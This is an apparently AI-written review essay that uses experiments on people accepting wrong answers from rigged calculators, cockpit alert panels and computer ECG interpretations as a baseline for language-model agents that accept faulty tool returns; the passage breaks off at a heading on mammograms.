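# Human acceptance of faulty calculators and instruments as a baseline for language-model agents

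## Silent faults and when accepting a result is a mistake

People rely on tools for arithmetic, measurement and look-up, and occasionally a tool returns a wrong result that looks like any other. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, tested this with American undergraduates. They programmed an on-screen calculator to add 15% to certain answers, so that 1994 − 1942 gave 60 instead of 52. Some students saw this subtraction as a word problem about a grandmother's age, and others saw only the numbers. Of the 94 students who used the calculator for it, 74 neither corrected the result nor entered the problem again.

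The same situation now arises with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers connect them to tools. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and acting on what they return. The model writes a request, such as a few lines of code or a database query. Other software runs the request and adds the result, called the tool return, to the text the model works from. The model then makes another request or writes its answer. Unless someone builds in a check, nothing in this loop tests whether the tool return is correct, so a wrong number can end up in a report or a payment.

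A silent fault is a wrong output that arrives in normal form, with no error message or warning. Many other tool failures are easy to see, such as a connection that times out. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) give an example of a silent fault in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. An agent asks a catalogue for the number of samples that meet two conditions, but the documentation gets the name of one filter slightly wrong. The catalogue's software drops the filter it does not recognise and returns the number of samples that meet the other condition alone, with a success status code. When the researchers sent plausible but slightly wrong requests to 15 public research services, 11 answered at least one request this way.

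*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave language models the output of a broken calculator, which the models often copied. The paper uses people as the standard for comparison, assuming that they have a rough expectation of what a correct result looks like and can therefore spot obviously wrong ones. For example, someone who multiplies 120 by 131 expects a number around 10,000 that ends in zero (the product is 15,720). The passage that makes this claim cites no study of people. One of the prompts in the experiments was still based on it, and told the model to check the sign, the magnitude and the last digit because people use such heuristics.

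The birthday problem casts doubt on this premise. LaCour and colleagues also cite earlier classroom research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating it and tended not to evaluate it afterwards. A weaker version of the premise may still hold, because an expectation need not be deliberate. A result can be odd enough to catch the attention of someone who was not checking at all. LaCour and colleagues call the point at which this happens the "passive threshold". The dispute is then about how odd a result has to be, and for whom, which experiments can measure.

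### What the studies count

"Override" is the most confusing of these terms because it describes a success in the calculator study and a failure in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026). In the calculator study, a student "overrode" the calculator by typing in the full problem, seeing the wrong result and entering the right answer anyway. In the agent study, the "override rate" is how often a wrong tool return replaces an answer that the model gets right without the tool. From here on, "correction" means what the students did and "displacement" means what happened to the agents' answers. The table applies these and the other terms to the birthday problem.

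| Term | Meaning | In the birthday problem |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Giving or acting on a wrong output as if it were right | Entering 60 |
| Correction | Giving the right answer despite a wrong output | Seeing 60, entering 52 |
| Re-check | Repeating or cross-checking a calculation after seeing its result | Typing 1994 − 1942 a second time |
| Reported suspicion | Telling someone that the tool seems to be wrong | Writing in the feedback box that the calculator was off |
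| False distrust | Rejecting or flagging an output that was correct | Seeing 52 and refusing to believe it |
| Displacement rate | How often users accept a wrong output on items they get right without the tool | The share who enter 60 among those who can do the subtraction unaided |

The usual measure of acceptance for agents is the adoption rate, which Yang and colleagues define as the share of cases in which planted content appears in the final answer, among those where a tool returned it. LaCour and colleagues don't publish an adoption rate. They mainly report the suspicion rate, which is the share of calculator users who corrected or re-checked a wrong result. Subtracting this from 100% does not give the acceptance rate, because a student who typed the subtraction twice, saw 60 both times and entered 60 was suspicious but still accepted the result, while one who saw 60 and entered 55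 was not suspicious but didn't accept the result either.

Agents, too, can doubt a result and still accept it. Yang and colleagues found cases where an agent's written reasoning questioned a tool's result, and sometimes included the correct value, but its final answer repeated the wrong one. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, therefore scores separately whether an agent treats a result as a problem, whether it changes its next step and whether it still reaches the goal. This separation comes from research on people who supervise automated systems, which distinguishes missing a malfunction from failing to respond to one. Dip and colleagues mark answers as correct, wrong or unknown. "Unknown" includes cases where the agent declines to give a number, an outcome that the calculator study's coding has no category for. Declining may be the best response when the tool is the only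 source of the answer.

Measuring false distrust requires trials in which the tool works, because a user who rejected everything would get a perfect score on wrong outputs alone. In the part of their study where models only accepted or rejected a calculator's output, Sun and colleagues therefore matched 300 wrong outputs with 300 correct ones. LaCour and colleagues gave half of their first sample a working calculator, and only 1.67% of those students re-entered the birthday subtraction. Re-checking was thus rare when the calculator worked, so the re-checks that followed wrong results were a reaction to those results.

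Kraishan's figure for agents looks much worse. In fault-free trials where the tool call in question had succeeded, agents still reported a problem 26.8% of the time. Some of that may not be false distrust, because a second language model did the coding and agreed with a human coder on 86% of a sample, and an agent that remarks on a problem has not necessarily rejected the result.

Repeating a calculation can reveal a transient fault, such as a slip of the finger on a keypad, because the fault disappears on repetition. A persistent fault, such as a wrong formula in a spreadsheet cell, recurs each time. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds in its test tasks for agents. Some faults spoil only the first call to a tool, while others, which the paper calls permanent, spoil every call. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) reuses those tasks but calls the permanent faults "persistent".

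LaCour and colleagues' calculator showed 60 however often a student typed the subtraction. The faults that Dip and colleagues planted in their test catalogue also recur on every call. In both set-ups, repetition produces the same wrong number, which looks like confirmation. Kraishan's faults fire only once, so repeating the call clears them. Other tests can reveal faults that repetition misses. Yang and colleagues' code executor, a tool that runs the agent's programs, multiplies every number in its output by a factor that stays fixed for the whole problem. Running the same code twice would not reveal this fault, but running 2 + 2 would, because the result would not be 4.

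### When acceptance is reasonable

A working calculator is right far more often than its user, so a sensible user accepts its result in most disagreements. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can show how much to trust the calculator. Suppose, using illustrative rather than measured rates, that the calculator is wrong 1 time in 1,000, the user's mental answer is wrong 1 time in 20, and the two kinds of error are independent. The user works out an answer mentally and sees a different one on the display.

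Over 100,000 calculations, the calculator is wrong about 100 times, and nearly all of these produce a disagreement. It is right 99,900 times, and in one-twentieth of those, 4,995 cases, the user has made a slip. That makes roughly 5,095 disagreements, with the calculator at fault in about 100 of them:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

So the calculator is at fault in about 2% of disagreements, and a user who always trusted their mental arithmetic instead would be wrong in nearly all of them.

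A plausibility check changes the arithmetic. Such a check tests a result against bounds, sign, size, last digit or common knowledge, without recomputing it exactly. Two years in the same century, for instance, cannot lie more than 100 years apart. Suppose that the user would misjudge a bound like this only 1 time in 100,000, and that the display breaks it:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.99

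Now the calculator is at fault about 99% of the time, assuming that every wrong result is far enough off to break the bound. If only one in ten is, the figure falls to 91%, which is still ample reason to reject the display. A failed check shows that a tool is probably wrong only if the check's false alarms are rarer than the faults it catches. For a calculator, a bound such as "it must be under 100" easily meets that standard, but an exact mental answer seldom does.

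Dip and colleagues apply similar reasoning in software that tests each return before the agent can use it. One test checks that the number of samples meeting a condition plus the number not meeting it equals the total, as it must in any correct catalogue. If a return fails a test with an estimated false-alarm rate of at most 1%, the software withholds the value. If it fails a less certain test, the software passes the value on with a warning.

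The 2% figure depends heavily on its inputs. The fault rate has to cover everything that can put a wrong number on the display, including the user's typing errors. LaCour and colleagues meant their rigged answers to represent such errors, as well as wrongly chosen procedures. The user's estimate of the fault rate should also change with experience. A user who has just seen the calculator make a gross error might put the rate at 1 in 10, which raises the probability that the calculator is at fault in the next disagreement to about 69%. Errors on the display and in the user's own estimate can also share a cause. Someone who has misunderstood the problem will make the same mistake when typing it in and when estimating the answer, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the answer is right.

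Even if the probability of a fault after a disagreement is only 2%, that is about twenty times higher than before. It is still too low to justify correcting the result, but retyping a subtraction takes a few seconds and is worth doing when the stakes are high. The calculation justifies accepting the display after comparing it with an expected answer and looking again. It is a weaker justification for a user who never formed an expectation and so had no disagreement to weigh, which may well describe many of the 74 students.

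The error in the birthday subtraction is easy to catch, because the answer must end in 2 (4 minus 2) and 60 does not. Other wrong outputs give even a careful user nothing to notice. When the catalogue drops a filter, the count it returns is well formed and self-consistent, and only someone with independent knowledge of the collection could tell from the number alone that it is wrong. Anyone else would have to send further queries to the same service. Users who accept such a count are relying on the tool for the information it is meant to supply, so a high acceptance rate on faults of this kind does not show poor judgement in a person or an agent. A fair baseline must therefore separate these faults from those a careful user could notice.

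The displacement rate is an attempt to do so. Yang and colleagues point out that adoption alone does not establish overreliance, since tools exist to provide what a model lacks, so they compute displacement only on items that a model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. This removes the questions the model could not have answered, but it does not remove all reasonable deference. By the arithmetic above, a model that is right 19 times in 20 should still defer to a code executor that fails once in 1,000 runs, unless the result is implausible on its face. Half of the faults in the study's code executor reverse the sign of the result, and accepting a negative sum of two positive numbers is much harder to defend than accepting a number that is off by 3%.

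Users also differ in which faults they could have known about. Without the tool, the 14 models in Yang and colleagues' study solved an average of 85% of the arithmetic problems, which included logarithms and powers to three decimal places. Hardly anyone can do those mentally, so the same wrong logarithm can be a fair test of an agent even if it would be an unfair test of a student.

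## Experiments with calculators rigged to give wrong answers

The students who accepted 60 as the answer to the birthday subtraction may never have had an expectation to compare it with. In an older American experiment, from 1980, Robert Reys, Bestgen, Rybolt and Wyatt rigged a calculator to give wrong answers and had students and adults who were good estimators check their estimates on it. Craghead (1991) reports in *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation* that even these good estimators usually accepted the calculator's answer and assumed that the mistake was in their own estimate.

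Craghead's account is second-hand and only a few sentences long. It doesn't give the sample size, the size of the errors or the share of people who objected. The size of the errors matters most, because estimates are approximate. Someone who estimates 2,741 × 628 by rounding it to 3,000 × 600 gets 1,800,000, about 5% above the true product. If the calculator's answer differs from that estimate by 5% or 10%, it makes sense to attribute the difference to rounding. If the answer is twice the estimate, a practised estimator has good reason to suspect the calculator or a typing mistake. The 1980 result therefore shows that skill at estimating did not protect people from every wrong answer, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to accept those answers.

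LaCour and colleagues cite two later uses of a rigged calculator to test how far highly numerate people defer to it. One is in Reys (1984), *Developing Computational Estimation Materials for the Middle Grades*, the final report of a project that wrote estimation lessons for grades 6 to 8. The other is in a 1998 article by Glasgow and Reys, *The Authority of the Calculator in the Minds of College Students*. LaCour and colleagues don't repeat the results of either, but they report full counts for their own three studies, which had 482 undergraduates in all.

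### The on-screen calculator and its four wrong answers

LaCour and colleagues told the students they were helping test a tutoring program. The students answered three sets of questions on a computer, in random order and without a time limit. During one set, a four-function calculator appeared on the screen. The problems in this set always came in the same order, and the calculator worked on the first two so students could get used to it. It gave a wrong answer on the third problem, the birthday subtraction, and on the fifth. The fifth asked what one credit hour cost a student who had paid $6,766 for four classes of three credit hours each. Students in the abstract condition saw only "6,766 divided by 12".

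The other two sets measured numeracy. One was a standard test of eight questions, mostly about health risks. The other had 20 harder questions on topics such as fractions, algebra, graphs and probability.

Study 1 tested 240 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. Half had a working calculator, and half had one that added 15% to the answers on the two target problems, so that a credit hour cost $648 instead of $563.83. Within each half, the researchers also varied the problem format (word problems or bare numbers) and the calculator's response time (immediate or four seconds). They expected the wait to lead students to work out at least a rough answer themselves.

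The problems were easy with a working calculator. In the group that had one, 97.5% of students got the birthday problem right, 86.67% got the tuition problem right, and nobody typed the tuition problem in twice.

Study 2, with 120 students at Texas Tech University, raised the error to 120%. The calculator now showed the grandmother's age as 114 and the cost of a credit hour as about $1,240. LaCour and colleagues dropped the delay and the working calculator and added two problems on which the calculator's answer broke a basic rule of arithmetic. It showed −63 for −9 × −7 and 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9. Study 3 repeated Study 2 with 122 new Texas Tech students and added a prize for good performance.

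In all three studies, students could choose whether to use the calculator. LaCour and colleagues counted a student as a user on a problem only if the student typed in the full problem and pressed the equals key. The table gives the suspicion rate, the share of these users who corrected or re-checked the answer.

| Problem | Correct answer | Answer shown | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
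| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 in Study 1, then 114 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 in Study 1, then about 1,240 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | not used | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | not used | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts because two of the percentages printed for Study 3 are wrong. The paper gives 52.21% for 53 of 96, which is 55.2%, and 38.30% for 28 of 94, which is 29.8%. The second looks like a copying error, since 38.30% is the correct figure for the 36 of 94 users who were suspicious of 3.45. The paper also gives the grandmother's birth year as 1945 where it introduces the larger calculator error. The answer 114 fits only 1942, because 52 plus 120% is 114, and 1945 would have produced 108.

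Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019) reported that 47% of respondents showed no suspicion when told that a grandmother born in 1945 was 114 in 1994. That figure seems to come from subtracting the misprinted 52.21% from 100%; the counts give 45% in Study 3 and 39% in Study 2. More importantly, only half of the students in each study read about a grandmother. The others saw just two four-digit numbers and a minus sign, and this difference mattered a great deal.

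### What made students suspicious

Suspicion of the birthday answer rose from 21% to 61% when the error grew from 15% to 120%. To test whether people notice large errors more easily, LaCour and colleagues combined the three studies in one analysis that allowed the effect of the larger error to differ between the two wordings. The larger error raised suspicion among students who had word problems but made no detectable difference among those who saw bare numbers.

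In pilot studies before Study 2, the researchers tried errors of 30%, 60%, 90% and 120% on a total of 61 students, and only the largest substantially increased suspicion. Applied to the birthday problem, these errors make the grandmother 68, 83, 99 and 114 years old. The first three are possible ages for a grandmother, but the fourth is almost unheard of. The pilot groups were small, but their results also suggest that students reacted more to an absurd age than to a large numerical error. Students who saw only "1,994 minus 1,942" had no age to judge and would have had to notice that two numbers in the 1900s cannot be more than 100 apart.

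The same reasoning can explain why the wording made no detectable difference in Study 1. Knowledge of the world could not have helped participants much there, since 60 is as plausible an age for a grandmother as 52, and few people know the price of a credit hour well enough to object to $648 instead of $564. LaCour and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that suspicion was too rare in that study for an effect to show.

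In the later studies, the researchers measured the effect of wording with a logistic regression, a model that estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The model also allowed for some students being generally more suspicious than others. In Study 2 the coefficient for concrete wording was 2.12, meaning it multiplied the odds of suspicion by about eight. For a student with a 20% chance of becoming suspicious of a bare-number problem, concrete wording would raise that chance to about 68%.

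The corresponding coefficient in Study 3 was 4.69, or odds about 109 times as high, which is too large to take literally. The model also gives an impossible result for the two rule-breaking problems. Its estimated odds of suspicion are more than two billion times lower for 0.5 × 0.9 than for −9 × −7, with a standard error of zero, even though the shares of suspicious users were almost identical, at 38% and 39%. Models like this can break down when they have only two answers from each student, which is probably what happened here. The size of the wording effect in Study 3 is therefore not credible, but its direction is, because it agrees with Study 2.

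Numeracy predicted suspicion in every study, though high numeracy did not guarantee it. The coefficients for the birthday and tuition problems were 0.20, 0.12 and 0.24 per point on the numeracy questions. The scores had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so a student one standard deviation above another had roughly 1.7 to 3 times the odds of becoming suspicious.

More numerate students used the calculator about as often as the others, even for problems as simple as −9 × −7, and only three of the 482 students never used it. Whatever protected the more numerate students from accepting wrong answers therefore took effect after they saw the result.

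Suspicion also depended heavily on the problem. In Study 2, 61% of users were suspicious of the birthday answer but only 15% of the tuition answer, although both were too high by the same percentage. LaCour and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, because fewer people can divide 6,766 by 12 in their heads than can subtract 1942 from 1994. That is plausible, but the problems also differ in other ways. Most people know roughly how long humans live, while $1,240 for a credit hour looks wrong only to someone who compares it with the total bill. At that price, six of the twelve credit hours would cost more than the whole $6,766.

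### Answers that broke a rule

LaCour and colleagues expected −63 and 3.45 to arouse more suspicion than answers that were merely too large, because two negative numbers cannot have a negative product and multiplying 0.9 by a half cannot make it bigger. Breaking these rules did not clearly raise suspicion in either study. In Study 2, 42% of the users who saw −63 and 74% of those who saw 3.45 showed no sign of suspicion.

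The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because the answer 114 also breaks a rule. LaCour and colleagues class it as an error of size, even though they point out that dates in the same century cannot be more than 100 years apart. Each type of error also appeared on only two problems, which differed in difficulty. The results are good evidence that a broken rule is not enough to make most people look again, but much weaker evidence about whether it makes them more likely to do so when everything else is equal.

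Students may also have known the rules without applying them. Most used the calculator for the first problem, 15% of 21, and LaCour and colleagues report that many of them multiplied 21 by 0.15. Those students had just used the fact that multiplying a number by a decimal below 1 gives part of that number. The same fact implies that 0.5 × 0.9 is half of 0.9, so it cannot be 3.45.

Another problem, on which the calculator worked correctly, suggests something similar about signs. Students had to simplify −5.25². By convention the square applies only to 5.25, so the answer is negative, but only 7 of the 120 students in Study 2 got it right. Most typed 5.25 × 5.25 and then gave a positive answer, apparently because they thought that two minus signs would cancel. They were misapplying the same rule that −63 violates. Many of the students who accepted −63 therefore probably knew the rule, though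 some may have been among the minority who handled the square differently.

No check on the calculator would have caught the mistake in this problem, because the students had misunderstood the notation and the display was correct for what they had typed. A student who repeated the calculation, or estimated 5 × 5 first, would have found nothing wrong.

LaCour and colleagues compare their results with earlier research on "operation sense", the tendency to judge a result by general principles. That research found that people were sensitive to constraints such as the rule that a multiple of 5 ends in 5 or 0. The students who accepted 60 ignored a similar constraint on the last digit. LaCour and colleagues suggest that students may lack this sense for some of the problems, or may use it less when they have a calculator. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because nobody judged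 the same wrong answers without a calculator. If the second is right, people using a calculator would notice fewer errors than a test on paper would suggest.

### The delay, the prize and earlier errors

The four-second delay had no detectable effect on suspicion and did not make students use the calculator less. Study 1 was a weak test of the effect on suspicion, since it produced only 28 suspicious responses across the two problems. Given the paper's standard error, the delay could have doubled the odds of suspicion or cut them by more than half. Earlier experiments had found that people switch to mental arithmetic when a calculator is slow, but LaCour and colleagues note that one of them paid participants according to how long they took. Their own students were under no time pressure and could wait.

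Study 3 offered a prize to test whether students had missed the errors because they didn't care. The researchers announced that 12 of the top 15% of performers would win a $5 gift card. Suspicion did not change significantly. Over all four problems, 37% of calculator uses in Study 2 and 41% in Study 3 led to a correction or a re-check. The rates for single problems changed much more. Suspicion of the tuition answer rose by 15 percentage points, while suspicion of −63 fell by 20. Because these rates shifted so much between two similar groups of students, they are a poor basis for conclusions about any single problem.

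LaCour and colleagues conclude that a lack of motivation does not explain their results. As evidence that the prize motivated students, they cite average numeracy scores of 16.63 in Study 3 and 14.44 in the first two studies. But they did not randomly assign students to a prize or no prize, and the comparison group included 240 students from another university, so part of the gap may reflect who took part. The prize was also small. With 12 cards for 122 students, the average participant could expect to win about 50 cents. The study shows that a token reward does not make people check calculators more, but it did not test what they would do if a wrong answer could cost them money or harm someone.

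Students who became suspicious of the birthday answer used the calculator about as often on later problems as those who did not. In Study 2 they were also no more likely to be suspicious of the two rule-breaking answers. Study 3 did find such a link, but in the same model that produced the impossible result for 0.5 × 0.9. Under Bayes' rule, a user who has seen a gross error should trust the next surprising result much less. Such a user can still reasonably use the calculator if they check its answers, but there is little sign that the suspicious students began to do so.

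A page at the end of each study invited "any feedback" on the students' experience. In Study 1, where the errors were small, only 4 of the 120 students with a faulty calculator mentioned a suspicion, although 20 had corrected or re-checked the birthday answer alone. With the larger errors, 47 of 120 mentioned a suspicion in Study 2 and 54 of 122 in Study 3. The students believed they were testing software, which gave them an unusually good reason to report a fault. But there was no direct question about the calculator, and a student who had retyped a problem might have attributed the strange answer to a misunderstanding.

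### What the suspicion rate leaves out

The suspicion rate overstates how many students corrected the wrong answer, because it includes those who re-checked and then entered it anyway. The paper does not report corrections and re-checks separately, so the 61% for the answer 114 is an upper limit on the share of users who corrected it. At least 34 of the 87 users did not, and the true number could be considerably higher.

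That can make the measure too generous for persistent faults, because a re-check achieves nothing unless the user goes on to doubt the tool. A re-check is nearly as good as a correction when the fault is transient, such as a typing error.

The rates describe only those who used the calculator. In Study 2, 48 of the 120 students did not type −9 × −7 in full, and many of them presumably knew the answer. Of the 72 who did, 30 (42%) let −63 pass without a sign of suspicion. This rate describes how users respond once they see a wrong answer. Those 30 were a quarter of all the students, which describes how often a faulty calculator would mislead a group who can choose when to use it. LaCour and colleagues say that they don't know how the non-users would have reacted. They suggest a design in which people first choose their own method and then have to use each method in turn.

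The comparison between small and large errors has a similar weakness to the comparison between prize and no prize. Study 1 took place at one university and Studies 2 and 3 at another, so the students differed as well as the size of the error. The comparison between wordings is more reliable because the researchers assigned wording at random within each study. Only Study 1 included a working calculator, so the later studies did not measure how often students would have retyped −9 × −7 or 0.5 × 0.9 after seeing a correct result. The number was probably not large, since there were almost no such re-checks in Study 1.

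The experiments also covered a narrow range of people and problems. All participants were American undergraduates who took part for course credit, and each saw at most four wrong answers. LaCour told Times Higher Education that students today have had less practice calculating by hand than earlier generations, and that people seem to mistake what a technology lets them do for their own ability. The experiments tested neither idea, because they included no older adults and did not ask students to rate their own ability. The paper proposes testing adults of different ages to see whether suspicion grows with age or with the habit of using a calculator.

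### Choosing between one's own answer and the calculator's

Most of the calculator users in these experiments probably had no answer of their own when the result appeared. In *What to Trust*, McCulloch, Kenney and Keene studied the case where users do have one. They surveyed 111 students in advanced calculus classes at four American high schools, all of whom had a graphing calculator from their school. The survey asked the students to imagine solving a problem, checking it on the calculator and getting a different solution, and then to say which solution they would trust and why.

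Sixty students (54%) chose the calculator and 39 (35%) chose their own work. The remaining 12 wanted to find the mistake before choosing. Students in both groups gave carelessness as a reason. Of those who trusted the calculator, 36 mentioned careless errors in written work, and of those who trusted themselves, 18 mentioned careless errors on the keypad.

Both reasons can be sound. A calculator's circuits rarely fail, but the number on the display also depends on what someone typed, and an expression with several brackets is easy to mistype. *Deciding What to Trust*, the conference version of the study by McCulloch, Kenney and Keene, quotes a student who reported "finger-calculator problems", usually a missing bracket or a misplaced decimal point. For that student, trusting the written solution may well be right more often than not.

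Other answers suggest that some students deferred to the calculator for reasons that had little to do with error rates. Thirteen of the students who chose the calculator cited its abilities, usually because they believed it does not make mistakes. A few said they would change their written work to match the display. Five said they had little confidence in their mathematics, but their teachers rated three of them as strong and only one as weaker than the class average. None of the students who trusted their own solution because they were confident in their ability had the highest rating. These groups are too small to prove much, but they show no sign that more confident students were more skilled.

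Sixteen of the students who chose the calculator and 13 of those who chose their own work said they would check for mistakes before committing themselves. Together they make up 29% of those who chose a side, not far above the 21% of calculator users who corrected or re-checked the birthday answer in Study 1. The two figures are not directly comparable, because students in the survey were told about the conflict, while those using the rigged calculator had to discover it. Saying one would check also takes less effort than checking. The good estimators of 1980 faced a real conflict, and by Craghead's account they usually deferred to the calculator, although they had only an estimate to defend, not a worked solution.

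McCulloch and colleagues also review classroom research on students who deferred to the calculator. Some studies describe students who treat it as a "black box" and accept its output without thinking about what the problem means. Others describe it as the "master" of students who do not understand the mathematics well enough to evaluate its results. But students in one study trusted their own work more than the calculator, even though they considered it useful. In another study, by Doerr and Zangor, students did not come to accept the calculator's results blindly in a class whose teacher insisted on questioning them.

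In the survey, students' choice between the calculator and written work was not significantly related to gender, teacher-rated ability or comfort with the calculator. This seems inconsistent with the finding that numerate students were more suspicious of the rigged calculator. The two results are compatible if numeracy mainly affects whether a person notices a conflict, since every student in the survey was told that there was one. Alternatively, the survey may have included too few weak students for a difference to show, because all 111 students were taking advanced calculus and their teachers rated them only against their classmates.

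## Experiments with professionals given wrong readings, advice or spreadsheets

The students who accepted a rigged calculator's answers were working for course credit, and a mistake had almost no consequences for them. Pilots and doctors train for years, and their mistakes can kill people. They can also usually check a computer's output against other instruments or their own reading of a scan. If training and responsibility make people less likely to accept wrong outputs, experiments on these professions should show it.

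### False alarms and missing alarms in the cockpit

Much of this research began in aviation. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied what happens when pilots rely on automated cues instead of checking the evidence themselves, and divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong cue, such as shutting down a healthy engine because a screen shows a fire warning. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it, such as overlooking a gauge in its red zone because no message appeared. The rigged calculator could cause only commission errors, since nobody relies on a calculator to watch for problems.

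The pilots in the study flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the engine-fire test, which used simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots of five other indicators of an engine fire that they could consult. When the crew alerting system showed a fire warning for an engine that was not on fire, virtually all the pilots shut the engine down.

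In a questionnaire afterwards, these same pilots wrote that the message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right procedure and did not follow it, so shutting down the engine is hard to explain as ignorance. It is also hard to explain as sensible caution, on the grounds that an unattended fire is so much worse than a lost engine that a pilot should act on the warning alone.

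Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots, when explaining their decisions, were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. A pilot who expects a fire to show on several instruments may honestly report having seen it on all of them. People's own accounts of what they checked are therefore a poor substitute for observing them.

Aviation Today mentions an experiment by other researchers in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the state of the aircraft. The difference is in the same direction as in the fire test, but the article does not describe what the crews saw, so it is unclear how many of the shutdowns were mistakes.

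Neither result shows how people would have done on the same task without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick throughout to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in all. Half of the students had an extra panel that displayed a message at each event and recommended a response. The researchers told them that this panel could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and the gauges were always accurate.

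On six events, the panel displayed nothing. Students who had the panel missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). On six other occasions, the panel displayed an instruction that the map or the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average (65%). Of the 39 students in this part of the analysis, one never followed a wrong instruction, while nine followed all six and another nine followed five. (In one place the report gives 65% as the aided students' accuracy on the events without a message, but its count of misses implies 59%. The 65% seems to be the commission rate.)

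Only the omission result has a control group, because students without the panel could not receive wrong instructions from it. The researchers also scored the six omission events generously, counting any button press as a sign that the student had noticed the event. On the 88 events where the panel worked, only correct presses counted, and the unaided students scored 82% and the aided students 94%.

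The panel was therefore useful overall. Across all 100 events, the aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses and the unaided students 83.68. But a student who had followed the panel every time would have scored 88, only 0.67 below the aided average. The aided students gained 5.64 points by catching some of the panel's 12 faults, but lost almost as many through their own mistakes on events where the panel was right.

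Error-prone mental arithmetic can justify deferring to a calculator, but these students could check the panel against gauges they knew to be infallible, so whenever the two conflicted, the panel had to be wrong. They also underestimated the panel's accuracy, estimating on average that 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Checking the gauges took attention from a joystick task that never stopped, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, but students without a panel worked under the same conditions and missed almost nothing.

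Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts. The researchers also compared the panel to a colleague, since people often put in less effort when they share a task, and to an authority figure, whose instructions people tend to follow. The questionnaire results partly support the comparison with a colleague. Students who agreed that the panel let them "off-load" responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation with commission errors was 0.66. Students who estimated that the panel gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. (The report's summary has this reversed, but the coefficients in its table are negative.) Distrust may have protected them, but students who checked the gauges would also have discovered more of the panel's faults.

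A student may follow a wrong instruction because they never look at the gauge, because they look without taking in what it shows, or because they see the conflict and give the panel more weight. The error counts don't show which of these happened, although they call for different remedies. The effect also appeared in a second experiment with 144 students, who followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions, whether they worked alone or in pairs.

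Nearly all the pilots followed the false warning, but they faced a single warning about a fire, which calls for quick action, while the students faced six routine prompts. The results therefore don't justify ranking the pilots below the students. They do show that professional training was not enough to prevent the error, even among people who could state the correct rule.

### Wrong readings of the heart

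In medicine, the evidence against a wrong output is often next to it. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a set of traces, and many machines print an automatic interpretation with them. A doctor who doubts the interpretation can check it against the traces, although reading them takes far more skill than reading a gauge.

In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), Southern and Arnsten gave the same ECG to a group of residents, doctors still in specialist training, but included an erroneous computer interpretation for only some of them. Of the residents who received the interpretation, 30% recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart muscle, compared with 10% of those who did not. The wrong interpretation thus accounts for about 20 percentage points of the 30%.

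The wrong interpretation changed what the residents recommended but not how they read the ECG. Among residents who thought the traces showed ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, 54% of those who had seen the wrong interpretation recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who had not. The computer's interpretation may have served as a second opinion, making residents more willing to act on a conclusion they had reached themselves.

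Yang and colleagues' agents showed a similar gap between judgement and action. However, the medical result is based on a single ECG, and the comparison among residents who saw ischaemia was only just statistically significant.

Advice that is often wrong can still help. In *The role of computerized diagnostic proposals*, 15 junior doctors specialising in cardiology and 15 from other branches of internal medicine interpreted 100 ECGs, first with no suggested diagnosis, then with one suggestion, which was deliberately wrong half of the time, and then with four suggestions, one of which was correct. Having suggestions significantly increased their accuracy. This may be because recognising the right diagnosis is easier than thinking of it, so a correct suggestion can help a doctor who is stuck, while a wrong one does no harm if the doctor can rule it out. Wrong suggestions could still have replaced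 right answers in some cases, even though average accuracy improved.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed research on people who over-rely on automation, focusing on healthcare. They also found that most studies reported better overall performance with decision support. But when they pooled four studies, incorrect advice raised the risk of a commission error by 26% compared with no advice. This increase is relative, so if 40 in 100 doctors would make a given mistake unaided, about 50 would make it after incorrect advice.

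The pooled effect is much smaller than the share of people who followed a wrong output in the cockpit experiments, partly because the two figures measure different things. A doctor who gives the wrong diagnosis after wrong advice might have given it anyway, and only a comparison with unaided doctors can remove such cases. The workload also differed, since participants in three of the four pooled studies had only one task, while Skitka's students had to steer at the same time. People with more to do may check less, so the pooled figure could understate the effect on a busy ward.

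### Radiologists and wrong mammogram scores

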